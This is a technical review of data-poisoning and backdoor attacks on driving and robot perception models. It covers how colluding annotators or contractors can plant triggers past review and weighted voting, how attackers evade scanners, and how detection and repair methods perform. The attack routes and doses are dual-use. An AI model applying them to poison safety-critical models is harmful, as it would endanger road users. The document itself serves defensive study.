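Most of the attacks on detectors described so far assume that the attacker can get false labels into the training data. Parsons and Li, whose own LiDAR attack keeps every label correct, call that assumption implausible. They argue that developers who use crowd workers or suppliers put labels through review stages designed to catch false ones, and that companies that annotate their own data tightly control the process.

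Saeeda and colleagues found that annotated data in the European car industry pass through several tiers of suppliers, whereas the second half of the argument is about a company that does everything itself. An employee of any of these suppliers could tamper with the data through their ordinary access to it.

Review makes false labels harder to plant, but how much harder depends on what they look like. If a reviewer rechecked a random tenth of COCO after the umbrella attack, the sample would contain about 180 images in which a person under an umbrella was labeled a stop sign, and the reviewer would easily see the pattern. A random tenth of the ShrinkBox labels would include about 60 slightly small boxes, which look like ordinary annotator errors. If the reviewer corrected only those, about 530 would remain.

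The public evidence on label quality doesn't strongly support either side. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by the labelling company Surge AI that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions in text was mislabelled. Emotion labels are much more open to dispute than car labels, so that figure is weak evidence about driving data. A limited search in December 2026 found no audit that counted label errors in a driving dataset and no independent account of quality failures at a labelling firm, though both may exist. Even a good audit would mostly measure how much honest error could conceal a false label, rather than whether anyone had planted one.

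Standard screening on crowd platforms also seems weaker than Parsons and Li suppose. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which eight workers labelled each Reddit post. The researchers admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Several prolific workers still labelled without reading, and agreement in the first two batches was 0.75 and 0.71, below the expected 0.80. The approval rates were uninformative because many employers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of poor reviews.

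The researchers then removed anyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time, and later admitted only workers who had agreed at least half the time. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but someone who deliberately mislabels only people under umbrellas would easily pass.

Test questions can also miss workers who mislabel only images with the trigger. If a worker answers 50 test questions and 1.5% of all images show the trigger, there is a 47% chance that none of the 50 does. A worker who sees one trigger image could mislabel it and still score 98%.

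Parsons and Li are probably right about a stranger, who has no access to the labels, and about crude changes to a dataset that someone reviews in full. They are less convincing about a supplier's staff. Their own threat model allows the attacker to insert samples by compromising a third party that distributes the dataset, and someone with that access could presumably edit the label files too.

### Consensus rules against coordinated workers

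Many developers replace the simple majority vote with a rule that gives reliable workers more weight. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. It estimates how often each worker is right by comparing their answers with everyone else's, re-weights the votes and repeats. In its simplest form, as Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, explain, the best weight for a worker is

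ln( (M − 1)p / (1 − p) )

where M is the number of classes and p is now the worker's chance of being right. With two classes, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. A worker who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so the rule treats their "yes" as evidence for "no". Somebody who lies constantly is therefore quite useful.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which Dawid–Skene withstood malicious annotators better than majority vote. Two of the twelve annotators were adversaries who were wrong more often than chance. With three labels per item, majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. With mediocre workers in place of the adversaries, the figures were 85.4% and 88.7%, so the adversaries lowered majority vote's accuracy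 by about four points and Dawid–Skene's by only half a point.

To plant a backdoor, a worker can label most images honestly and lie only about those with the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 1.5% of images, and a worker always mislabels those but labels 98% of the rest correctly. Their overall accuracy is about 96.5%, which earns a weight of 3.3. On an image with the trigger, this worker would outvote two honest colleagues with weights of 2.2 and 0.4. Reliability weighting can thus give an attacker who is usually accurate more power than a plain vote would.

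Collusion is a further problem because these rules infer annotators' reliability from how they agree with one another. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) note that some models of this family fit the data equally well if every label is flipped. They choose between the two solutions by starting from the majority vote, which works only if the majority is honest.

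*RDPP-TD* (2025) tested the effect of malicious workers in a simulation of people reporting sensor readings. A standard weighting rule coped with many bad workers who acted separately, but failed when a large share of them colluded. The paper's own rule, which adds a reputation score, did better, but it also performed worse when the colluders had good reputations.

Numeric labels are easier to corrupt than class names because a single worker can report an extreme value. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) found that 10% of workers, by choosing their answers carefully, could greatly increase the error of rules that combine workers' numeric answers. Bounding boxes are also vulnerable because their coordinates are numbers. If a developer averages three boxes and one worker draws an edge 15 pixels too far in, the merged edge moves by 5 pixels. Taking the median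 of the three would prevent this unless two of the workers collude.

Some methods do address coordinated workers. Ma and Olshevsky compare each worker with many others and discard the most extreme comparisons before estimating reliability. Their method outperformed twelve others when they corrupted some of the workers in real datasets. Its guarantee holds only if each worker shares tasks with enough different people that the colluders cannot dominate any one group, which is another reason to assign work at random.

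*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that can in principle tolerate a dishonest majority, as long as the number of honest annotators is at least the square of the number of classes (100 for ten classes). The method also assumes that adversaries cannot see the honest annotators' answers, so it does not cover a compromised contractor who can.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) drops that assumption as well. It allows the colluders to outnumber the honest workers and to know everything they do, if the developer judges some items personally. How many items the developer must check depends on the share of reliable workers and the accuracy required, and does not grow with the number of workers. However, the guarantee concerns overall accuracy, so a developer who accepts 5% error could meet the target and still have a backdoor that needs false labels on 1%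 of the data.

None of these tests appears to have used workers who lie only when a trigger is present, so their results probably overstate how well the rules work. Reviewing disagreements may help more than refining the vote. In the example where 5% of workers collude and each image gets three labels from randomly chosen workers, the colluders win the vote on 725 images, and an honest worker disagrees on about 712 of them. A separate reviewer who looked at every split vote would see nearly all of the images the colluders win, but would also see many votes split by honest mistakes. If honest workers err on 5% of images, about 14,000 of the 100,000 votes would be split.

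Cutting costs can weaken this check. *Minority Reports* (2025) studies which repeat labels a platform can cancel to save money. If a developer cancels the third label whenever the first two agree, the colluders win on the same 725 images, but no honest worker sees 250 of them.

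## Tests of methods that find poisoned samples or poisoned models

Comparing annotators' answers doesn't expose poisoned samples if the labels are correct or if a single contractor supplied all of them. A developer can instead look for traces that the poison leaves in a model, in three main ways. Filters remove suspicious samples before the final model trains on them. Scanners examine a finished model, usually by trying to reconstruct a trigger. Repair methods weaken a backdoor, either through further training or while the model is running. None of these methods needs the trusted record of each sample that hash checks on web images require, but most offer no guarantee of the kind that certified voting provides.

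Researchers often test detection methods on models with 5–10% of their training data poisoned. An outside attacker could usually poison far less, which can make the poisoning harder to detect.

### Filtering the training set

Most filters need a preliminary model that has already trained on the suspect data, because they look for samples that this model treats unusually. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned samples lie in sparse regions of CLIP's embeddings, far from their neighbours. One of the scores they use for a sample q is

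score(q) = average over its k nearest neighbours o of d(q)/d(o)

where d is the distance from a sample to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for q and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, while an ordinary sample scores about 1.

Huang and colleagues aimed for a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 300 pairs in CC3M. They report that scoring samples by how few similar ones lie nearby finds the poisoned samples with high accuracy, whereas filters designed for labelled data can fail. A low poisoning rate may help this method, because each poisoned sample then has few others like it nearby. Cleaning CC3M took less than 15 minutes on four graphics processors, presumably not counting the preliminary training. In the original CC3M, they also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted, and a popular open CLIP model had learned it.

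Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, look for poisoned images by adding random noise to labelled images. A model that has learned a strong trigger tends to keep assigning a poisoned image to the attacker's class despite the noise, while its output for a clean image changes more. Each image's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over three noisy copies. For example, a clean image with changes of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.55 scores 0.45, while a poisoned image might score 0.01. The filter flags every image that scores at or below a threshold, which the researchers set using 100 images known to be clean.

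RPP comes with a certificate. According to Lin and colleagues, the filter is certain to flag a poisoned image if the size of the trigger is at least

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The model gives the attacker's class a probability of p when the trigger is present, and noise changes the probabilities for that image by at most ζ on average. A noisy copy without the trigger has a probability of at most q of being classified as the attacker's class. The size of a trigger is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, R is about 1.26. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in all three colours gives a size of 1.73, which is above R and so would be enough.

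The certificate does not cover weaker triggers, and it assumes that noise always makes the attacker's class less likely. The preliminary model must also have learned the backdoor already, and the developer has to estimate ζ.

A second guarantee is that, with the main settings, the filter will flag a clean image with a probability of at most 0.05 + 1/101, or about 6%. In the tests, however, it flagged up to 31% of clean images. This may be because the preliminary model's output is more stable for the images it is checking, which it has trained on, than for the 100 calibration images, which it has not.

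RPP still did better than most of the 12 older defences in the comparison. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had twice as many images as the smallest, it found 87–97% of the poisoned images, depending on the trigger, and flagged 3–25% of the clean ones. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, it found 52–100% of the poisoned images, and several older filters found almost none. Class imbalance matters for driving data, where some signs and vehicles are very rare.

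Against a small patch on the more balanced version of CIFAR-10, RPP detected 96.7% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean ones. If it performed the same way on one million images, 250 of them poisoned, it would remove about 242 poisoned images and 32,000 clean ones. Only one in 133 flagged images would be poisoned, so a flag would be very weak evidence of an attack. But the eight poisoned images left would probably be too few for a backdoor. For 250 to remain, the attacker would have to plant about 7,600.

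Those rates may not hold at such a low dose. Lin and colleagues chose doses at which the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. A short preliminary training run might not learn a backdoor from 250 examples, even if the full run later would.

They also tested two attackers who knew how the filter worked. One used fainter triggers and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP found 99.7% of these images when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. The other attacker added noise to some triggered images and left their labels correct, which reduced detection to 90% with equal classes and 60% with unequal ones.

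### Reconstructing a trigger from a finished model

A company that downloads or buys a model often has no training data to filter, but it can search for a pattern that makes the model assign many different pictures to one class. Making a clean model classify any sign as a speed-limit sign should take a large change to the picture, but a small yellow square may be enough in a backdoored model. The company repeats the search for every class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change.

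IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a programme on such scanners in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction arguably its most successful approach in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights is faster but works poorly on large models. They also found that clean models often pick up "natural" backdoors, for instance by associating cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

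Low doses make reconstruction much less reliable. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested scanners on models poisoned with roughly the smallest dose that kept each attack effective. The developers of one scanner, UNICORN, had reported 95% detection accuracy against a small patch at a poisoning rate of 5%, which would be 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At 0.1%, or 50 images, the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time, but Yang and colleagues measured UNICORN's accuracy at 54%. The figure for another scanner, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%.

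Even these lower figures overstate how well the scanners work, because UNICORN also raised false alarms in 48% of its runs on clean models, and BTI-DBF did so in all of them. With a stricter threshold, BTI-DBF detected only 12% of the backdoors and still raised false alarms in 60% of its runs on clean models. However, the high figures come from the scanners' original papers, so differences in models and scoring may explain some of the drop.

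Yang and colleagues argue that scanners fail partly because some classes are easy to recognise anyway. A search for the strongest possible stop-sign image may produce something like a red octagon, whose high score hides the smaller effect of a trigger. Their method uses ten clean images per class to learn the class's ordinary features, then penalises the search for relying on them. In a scanner called MMBD, the quantity to maximise for class t becomes

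g_t(z) − max g_k(z) − λC_t(z)

where z is the image that the search constructs, g_k(z) is the model's score for class k, and the maximum covers all classes except t. C_t(z) measures how closely the features of z resemble the ordinary features of class t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the search can no longer use the octagon and "stop sign" still reaches an unusually high score, a backdoor is a likely explanation.

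They added the penalty to three other scanners but not to UNICORN or BTI-DBF, so nobody knows how much of those two scanners' lost accuracy it would recover. The table shows results for the small patch at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is 50 images in CIFAR-10 and about 39 in the German traffic-sign dataset. Arrows show the change after adding the penalty.

| Scanner | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | Traffic signs, detected | Traffic signs, false alarms |
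|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 54% | 48% | 12% | 54% |
| BTI-DBF | 72% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 90% → 100% | 28% → 30% | 72% → 82% | 38% → 26% |
| PT-RED | 0% → 54% | 38% → 28% | 44% → 42% | 58% → 34% |
| MMBD | 82% → 92% | 14% → 4% | 52% → 78% | 24% → 14% |

The improved MMBD is clearly the best of these, but it still misses about a fifth of the backdoors in traffic-sign models. Each percentage comes from only ten models, each scanned five times. Other triggers were harder to find. Against one that subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, the improved MMBD succeeded 36% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and 88% at 10%. These two results use the same scanner and attack, so they are better evidence that the poisoning rate affects detection than the comparison with the scanners' original papers is.

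An attacker can also make the backdoor harder to find without using more false labels. Yang and colleagues added the trigger to some images from other classes and left those labels correct, so the model learned to misread mainly the one class they were targeting. With 50 falsely labelled images, the improved MMBD detected the backdoor in 96% of runs. Adding 50 correctly labelled images with the trigger reduced this to 70%, and adding 150 reduced it to 46%. An attack designed to defeat the penalty used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", but the scanner still caught it in at least 90% of runs.

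### Scanning a prompt-tuned CLIP model

CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues published in April 2026, scans for backdoors that a dishonest company has hidden in the small network it adds to CLIP during prompt tuning. The scanner takes 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the customer's task and, for each class, searches for a faint overlay that makes the model assign all of them to that class.

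The scanner classified 47 of 50 models correctly. It missed two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Every backdoored model was trained on data with 10% of the images poisoned, so the test doesn't show how well the scanner works at low poisoning rates.

One attacker tried to evade the scanner by training the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. This reduced the attack's success rate by 30–40%, and the scanner could still detect the backdoor.

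Jindal and colleagues then repaired the models by adding the reconstructed overlays to clean images with correct labels and training each model a little further on these images. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 81%. The repair worked because they knew what to train against, as did the researchers who retrained language models against one particular behaviour. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

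### Comparing a detector's candidate boxes with its training data

DistScan, which Wang and colleagues describe in an August 2026 paper, detects backdoors in object detectors by checking the classes of their candidate boxes. It examines the candidates before non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that drops boxes that heavily overlap a better-scoring one. If 30% of the labelled objects in the training data are pedestrians, then roughly 30% of a clean detector's candidates should be pedestrians too. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors shift these shares even in images without a trigger, so DistScan raises an alarm if the shares differ too much from those in the training data.

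In its main test, DistScan found 204 of 216 backdoored object detectors, whose triggers made objects change class, disappear or appear throughout the scene. The test also included 72 clean detectors, and all the models were YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. DistScan raised one false alarm across 12 combinations of attack, dataset and network, each with 18 clean models for comparison. An older scanner that reconstructs triggers found none of the backdoors because it looks for a local trigger that turns one particular class into another.

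Several choices favoured DistScan. Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they were testing, and they kept only backdoors that almost completely disabled the backdoored detector when the trigger was present. In a further test on 360 models, which included attacks on individual objects and newer networks, the average AUROC was 0.87. A randomly chosen backdoored model therefore had an 87% chance of looking more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is useful but not enough to approve a model for use in a car.

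The tests used different poisoning rates, but the main results are grouped by attack, not by rate. A small number of false labels would probably shift the class shares less than a large number would. For example, an attack that affects only how people under umbrellas are labeled might be very hard to see in a detector's overall statistics.

### Correcting predictions while the model runs

A car already on the road must interpret a suspicious sign immediately. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, correct individual predictions without changing the model. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and they found that a trigger often shifts these numbers in much the same direction in every image. Their method, FIRE, estimates this shift as

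b = ½(m_flagged − m_clean) + ½(m_flagged − m_altered)

where each m is an average of a layer's numbers. The first is over images that another system has flagged as containing a trigger, the second over clean images, and the third over the flagged images after blurring and colour changes, which tend to damage a trigger more than the rest of the picture. FIRE subtracts b from the numbers for the current image and passes the result through the remaining layers. It tries the layers in order and keeps the first answer that differs from the original.

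FIRE depends on another method to recognise triggered inputs, and bases its estimate on the ones it has seen so far. In a traffic-sign model with a small-patch backdoor, accuracy on signs with the trigger was 4% without repair. With repair, it was 77% on the first flagged sign and 87% on the tenth. Across all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, accuracy on the tenth flagged image ranged from 42% to 89%. For three of the seven attacks on traffic-sign models, accuracy was lower on the tenth image than on the first, although Ahlers and colleagues describe steady improvement as more flagged images arrive. A repair took about 12 to 26 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with more than a second for an earlier method.

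Mistakes in flagging matter more than the tests suggest. When a fifth of the flagged images were clean, average accuracy on the tenth image fell only from 73% to 69%, but that figure covers images with the trigger. FIRE keeps the first answer that differs from the model's own, so it could replace a correct reading of a wrongly flagged clean sign with an error.

In a car, the first ten flagged images might also be ten frames of the same sign. The estimated shift could then include features of the sign, and subtracting it might remove useful information along with the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues tested separate images, trained all their models with 10% of the data poisoned, and did not test a trigger designed to defeat FIRE.

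### Physical triggers and LiDAR

All the detection and repair rates above come from tests in which researchers added triggers digitally to ordinary images. A real sticker affects a model less consistently. That could weaken RPP, which relies on the model's output staying stable when a trigger is present, and FIRE, which relies on the trigger causing a similar shift each time. CLIP-Inspector searches for faint overlays covering the whole picture, which are quite unlike a sticker on a sign. Physical triggers may be less of a problem for DistScan because it doesn't search for the trigger, but it still works only if the backdoor changes the detector's behaviour on clean images.

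A simpler defence, adding correctly labelled cars with loaded roofs, weakened the backdoor only moderately in the LiDAR experiments with a cargo bag. Image scanners can't be applied directly to LiDAR data, because they adjust the brightness of pixels in a fixed grid. Reese and colleagues found that adapting a detection method to a new kind of data took considerable work even when the basic idea stayed the same. A LiDAR version of trigger reconstruction would have to search over where to add points and allow for differences between scans.

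## What perception models are trained on and which results carry over

How far the experimental results apply to a real car or robot depends on the data its models were trained on. Developers' papers and model cards from 2025 and 2026 describe training on web images, online driving video, contributed recordings and private fleet data, often in the same system. Several of the largest developers disclose little about the mix.

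### Web images in current encoders

Web images still reach many driving systems through their image encoders. *S2Planner* (2026) describes a driving planner built on DINOv3, and *Latent-WAM* (2026) one built on the older DINOv2. *DINOv2* (2023) reports collecting 1.2 billion images from a public archive of crawled web pages and selecting about 142 million, mainly for their resemblance to pictures in trusted datasets such as ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) reports selecting 1.69 billion images from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts.

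Both selections kept roughly one image in ten. If poisoned images passed at the same rate as clean ones, the attacker would lose nine-tenths of them, but the poisoning rate would not change. An attacker whose poisoned images resembled ImageNet pictures might get most of them through, raising the poisoning rate nearly tenfold. Nobody appears to have tried this. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that automatic selection of this kind still relies on unvetted images. They propose a filter trained on examples of altered images, but it may not recognise a new kind of trigger.

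Neither DINO encoder learned from captions, which probably makes poisoning harder. The experiment on caption-free training that achieved success rates above 50% poisoned 0.2% of the data, which would be about 284,000 images in DINOv2's training set. Other systems do use captioned data. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model built on SigLIP, an encoder that, like CLIP, was trained on image-text pairs. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes a driving model that reuses the encoder of a more general vision-language model.

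One encoder can also influence the training of another. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used DINOv2 to pick about five-sixths of its 160.75 million training images, mostly from a private pool of 2 billion web images. Li and colleagues argue that weaknesses in shared encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP spread to every system built on them. The concern is fair, but experiments with detectors suggest that retraining the encoder removes much of an ordinary backdoor.

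Some developers don't use web images. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (*BADAS-3.0*, 2026) trained a driving model's encoder from scratch on about 110,000 hours of private dashcam video and found that this worked better than general video. Buying expired domains would not affect such a model.

### Private fleets, dashcams and shared robot data

Disclosure can vary even within one company, as NVIDIA's driving models show. The model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 80,000 hours of driving, more than a billion images, and 17 public datasets that supplemented the company's own data. NVIDIA has released 1,727 hours of recordings that include some of the training and test data, so the public can inspect at most about 2% of the 80,000 hours. The card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) raises the total to about 115,000 hours. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) notes that the newer model's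 sources include NVIDIA's own open dataset, but that no list of other public datasets comparable to the one for the earlier model is available.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, discloses less. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a second model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. It does not give the amount of training data or the share from each source. According to Waymo (2026), the simulator is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The company, quoted in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, describes Genie 3's training videos only as very numerous and diverse. An outsider therefore cannot calculate what share of Waymo's training data came from the web.

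Customers can contribute recordings directly to openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma. *openpilot 0.11* invites users to upload them and describes a world model trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving video. The network that drives the car learns inside the world this model simulates. Shuai and colleagues showed, in a different system, that a poisoned world model can mislead a planner trained only on correct driving.

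Researchers also use dashcam video from the internet and from commercial suppliers. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), an NVIDIA study, licensed driving data from the dashcam company Nexar. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) assembled 36,204 hours of footage from 82,484 YouTube uploads and publishes the video identifiers instead of the videos, much as LAION publishes image addresses. An attacker cannot buy somebody else's YouTube identifier, and YouTube normally gives a replacement video a new one, so the attacker would have to upload altered footage before the researchers chose their videos and get it past their manual screening.

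One upload can yield many samples. *GHOST* (2026) extracted more than 650,000 automatically labelled frames from 30 hours of YouTube footage. At that rate, *CROWD*'s average upload of 26 minutes would yield about 9,500 frames, though many would be nearly identical.

In robotics, some large datasets come from a few known machines. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed robot. SmolVLA's training data was far more open to outsiders. Shukor and colleagues used 481 datasets that members of the public had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These contained 10.6 million frames, so the average dataset supplied about 22,000, or 0.2%. The researchers filtered the datasets by robot type, size and general quality, and used a model to rewrite unclear task descriptions. Those steps would remove careless work, but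 probably not a competent demonstration with an odd object in view.

In the closest robot experiment, Kalra and colleagues poisoned 2.31% of the data. The same share of SmolVLA's data would be about 245,000 frames, or 11 datasets of average size. An attacker could plausibly make 11 datasets, but it would be much more work than contributing one.

### Exposure of the road-scene detector

Suppose the encoder was trained on 400 million web pairs and the detector's developers fine-tuned it on one million labelled fleet frames. The table uses 2023 domain prices and the earlier assumptions about roadside objects. It also assumes an everyday trigger appears in 1.5% of fleet frames, the same share as in the umbrella experiment in *CIS-BA*. The last row applies only if the developers add public video to their own.

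| Route | Who could alter the data | Plausible reach | Closest tested dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Anyone with $1,000 | About 200,000 pairs (0.05%), few with suitable captions | 300 pairs in 3 million (0.01%), false captions |
| Web pages before collection | Owners of the pages | Unknown | The same 300 pairs |
| Roadside objects | Anyone nearby | 12 frames (0.0012%), or 1,200 (0.12%) with objects at 100 places | About 3,000 images (8%), correct labels, simulated |
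| One annotator doing 1% of the work, one label per frame | That annotator | 10,000 frames (1%), about 150 with the trigger | About 1,065 images (0.9%), false labels |
| Annotation contractor | An insider or intruder | All frames, about 15,000 with the trigger | The same 1,065 images |
| Public dashcam video | Anyone who uploads it | About 9,500 frames (0.9%) per upload | 853 edited sequences (2.5%), Shuai and colleagues |

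The contractor's 15,000 frames would exceed the amount of poisoned data in the umbrella attack, whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters. Roadside objects fall short on both measures. Someone uploading video might need only a few accepted recordings, but the developers would have to select those recordings and keep most of their frames.

Poisoning the encoder's web-scraped image-caption pairs is realistic only if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the data, because poisoning 0.01% of the data would require 40,000 suitable captions.

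### Why neither 250 frames nor 0.5% can be carried over

Two detection studies suggest that an attack on the fleet set of one million frames would need thousands of poisoned frames. *MIRAGE* poisoned 0.5% of its LiDAR frames, and the umbrella attack levelled off at 0.9% of its images. Those shares would be 5,000 and 9,000 frames in the fleet set. The language-model result, in which 250 documents made models write gibberish, suggests an attack with only 250 frames, or 0.025% of the set, which is 20 to 36 times fewer.

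The lower number comes from text, where one document probably gives a model far more chances to learn a behaviour than one camera frame does. That number is not a general threshold, even for text.

The percentages are also hard to apply to larger datasets, because neither study tested whether the same number of poisoned frames still worked after clean frames were added. If it did, the umbrella attack would need about 1,065 poisoned frames in a set of one million, instead of the 9,000 that its percentage implies, and *MIRAGE* would need only its original 16. That figure is doubtful even for the small dataset it came from.

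### Differences between text and road scenes

Perception models usually train on the same data many times, whereas language models typically train on most pretraining text once. *Latent-WAM* made 100 passes over its driving data, and Shuai and colleagues made 20. With 100 passes, 250 poisoned frames would appear 25,000 times. This repetition should help the attacker, but nobody appears to have isolated its effect in a detector, and repeated frames teach a model less than new ones. The advantage may also shrink as datasets grow, because the models in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) made only about 1.6 to 4.5 passes over 6.3 million short clips.

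Triggers are harder to keep rare in road scenes than in text. The gibberish experiments used a phrase that ordinary text was unlikely to contain, while a million street scenes would include many umbrellas. If 15,000 frames show a person under an umbrella, an attacker who falsifies 1,000 of them leaves 14,000 correct examples. By the one-weight calculation used earlier, the attacker would need to falsify about 3,000. In the LiDAR experiment with a cargo bag, correctly labelled cars with loaded roofs moderately weakened the backdoor, which partly supports this. An attacker can avoid most of this problem by using a distinctive object as the trigger.

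The number of objects in an image can help or hinder an attack. A frame with five triggered cars gives the detector five false examples, so the attacker should need fewer frames, though nobody has measured how many fewer. Chan and colleagues found that hiding an object is harder than adding a false one, so making a car brake for nothing is easier than making it fail to detect a pedestrian.

Fine-tuning an encoder on carefully chosen driving data tends to weaken a backdoor in it. Liu and colleagues measured a large drop in the attack's success rate after retraining only part of an encoder. *Latent-WAM* appears from its parameter counts to have retrained the whole DINOv2 encoder, which should weaken a backdoor further. Waymo also trains smaller models to imitate its large ones. If the data used for that training don't contain the trigger, the smaller model may never learn the backdoor, but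 this is also untested. These steps protect less against poisoned fleet data, because those data are part of the fine-tuning.

Checking that successive frames agree helps only if the trigger is visible in just some of them. Shuai and colleagues measured an 86.2% rate of combined failures when their inserted rider appeared in all four input frames, and 64.8% in a test that also included sequences where it appeared in only some. A trigger that stays in view can cause the same mistake in every frame, as the umbrella attack nearly did, and averaging over time would then do little to correct it.

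A second sensor helps against poisoning mainly if a separate detector interprets its data, though this claim rests on argument rather than measurement. An attacker can sometimes fool both sensors without poisoning the training data. Gupta and Passerone describe a spoofing attack that defeats sensor fusion by keeping the camera and LiDAR data consistent.

Waymo's main perception network fuses data from its sensors. The company also checks every planned path with a validation layer, which *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes as independent. That layer can reject a path that would hit a detected pedestrian. But Waymo says that objects identified by the foundation model support safety validation, so if a backdoor made that model miss a pedestrian, the validation layer might miss the pedestrian too.

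### The strongest case for each reading

The case for treating every open source as a risk depends only on the threshold growing much more slowly than the dataset, so it holds even if the threshold isn't always 250. The language-model experiments found this slow growth, and the theory predicts it for a rare trigger. If the threshold does grow that slowly, adding clean data gives little protection. The developer also doesn't know the threshold, and the attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work.

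Some features of current designs strengthen this case. Waymo reports that it has replaced many specialised models with fewer, larger ones, and in several poisoning experiments larger models were easier to backdoor. Waymo's driving system, its simulator and the "critic" that reviews its driving all come from the same foundation model. If a backdoor in that model survived later training, the critic might fail to detect the same pedestrian as the driving system. SmolVLA, a robot control model, was trained on data from hundreds of contributors, each of whom controlled both the images and the actions in their data.

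The opposing case is that laboratory attackers start with access that real attackers rarely have. An outsider cannot edit the private recordings used to train NVIDIA's or Waymo's models. An object placed by the road would appear in only a handful of frames, all correctly labelled. A poisoned web image has to be selected for training, and its effect has to persist despite clean examples and fine-tuning. The trigger then has to work through a real camera, and success rates often fell when Dunnett and colleagues moved from digital triggers to photographs of real signs.

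Careful labelling also makes poisoning harder. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a second annotator checked every human-written explanation used to train the model, and that experienced auditors reviewed 10–20% of them. But people verified only about a tenth of all the explanations, and models produced the rest. Automatic labelling reduces what a dishonest annotator can change but makes the labelling model a more valuable target.

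On balance, the evidence is reassuring about a stranger attacking a large private fleet. It is more worrying for shared robot datasets and for labels that pass through a contractor, because one person could control thousands of samples in either. The risk to encoders trained on web captions is unclear. Getting images into the data is cheap, but nobody has tested whether a few hundred suitable ones would affect a fully fine-tuned detector.
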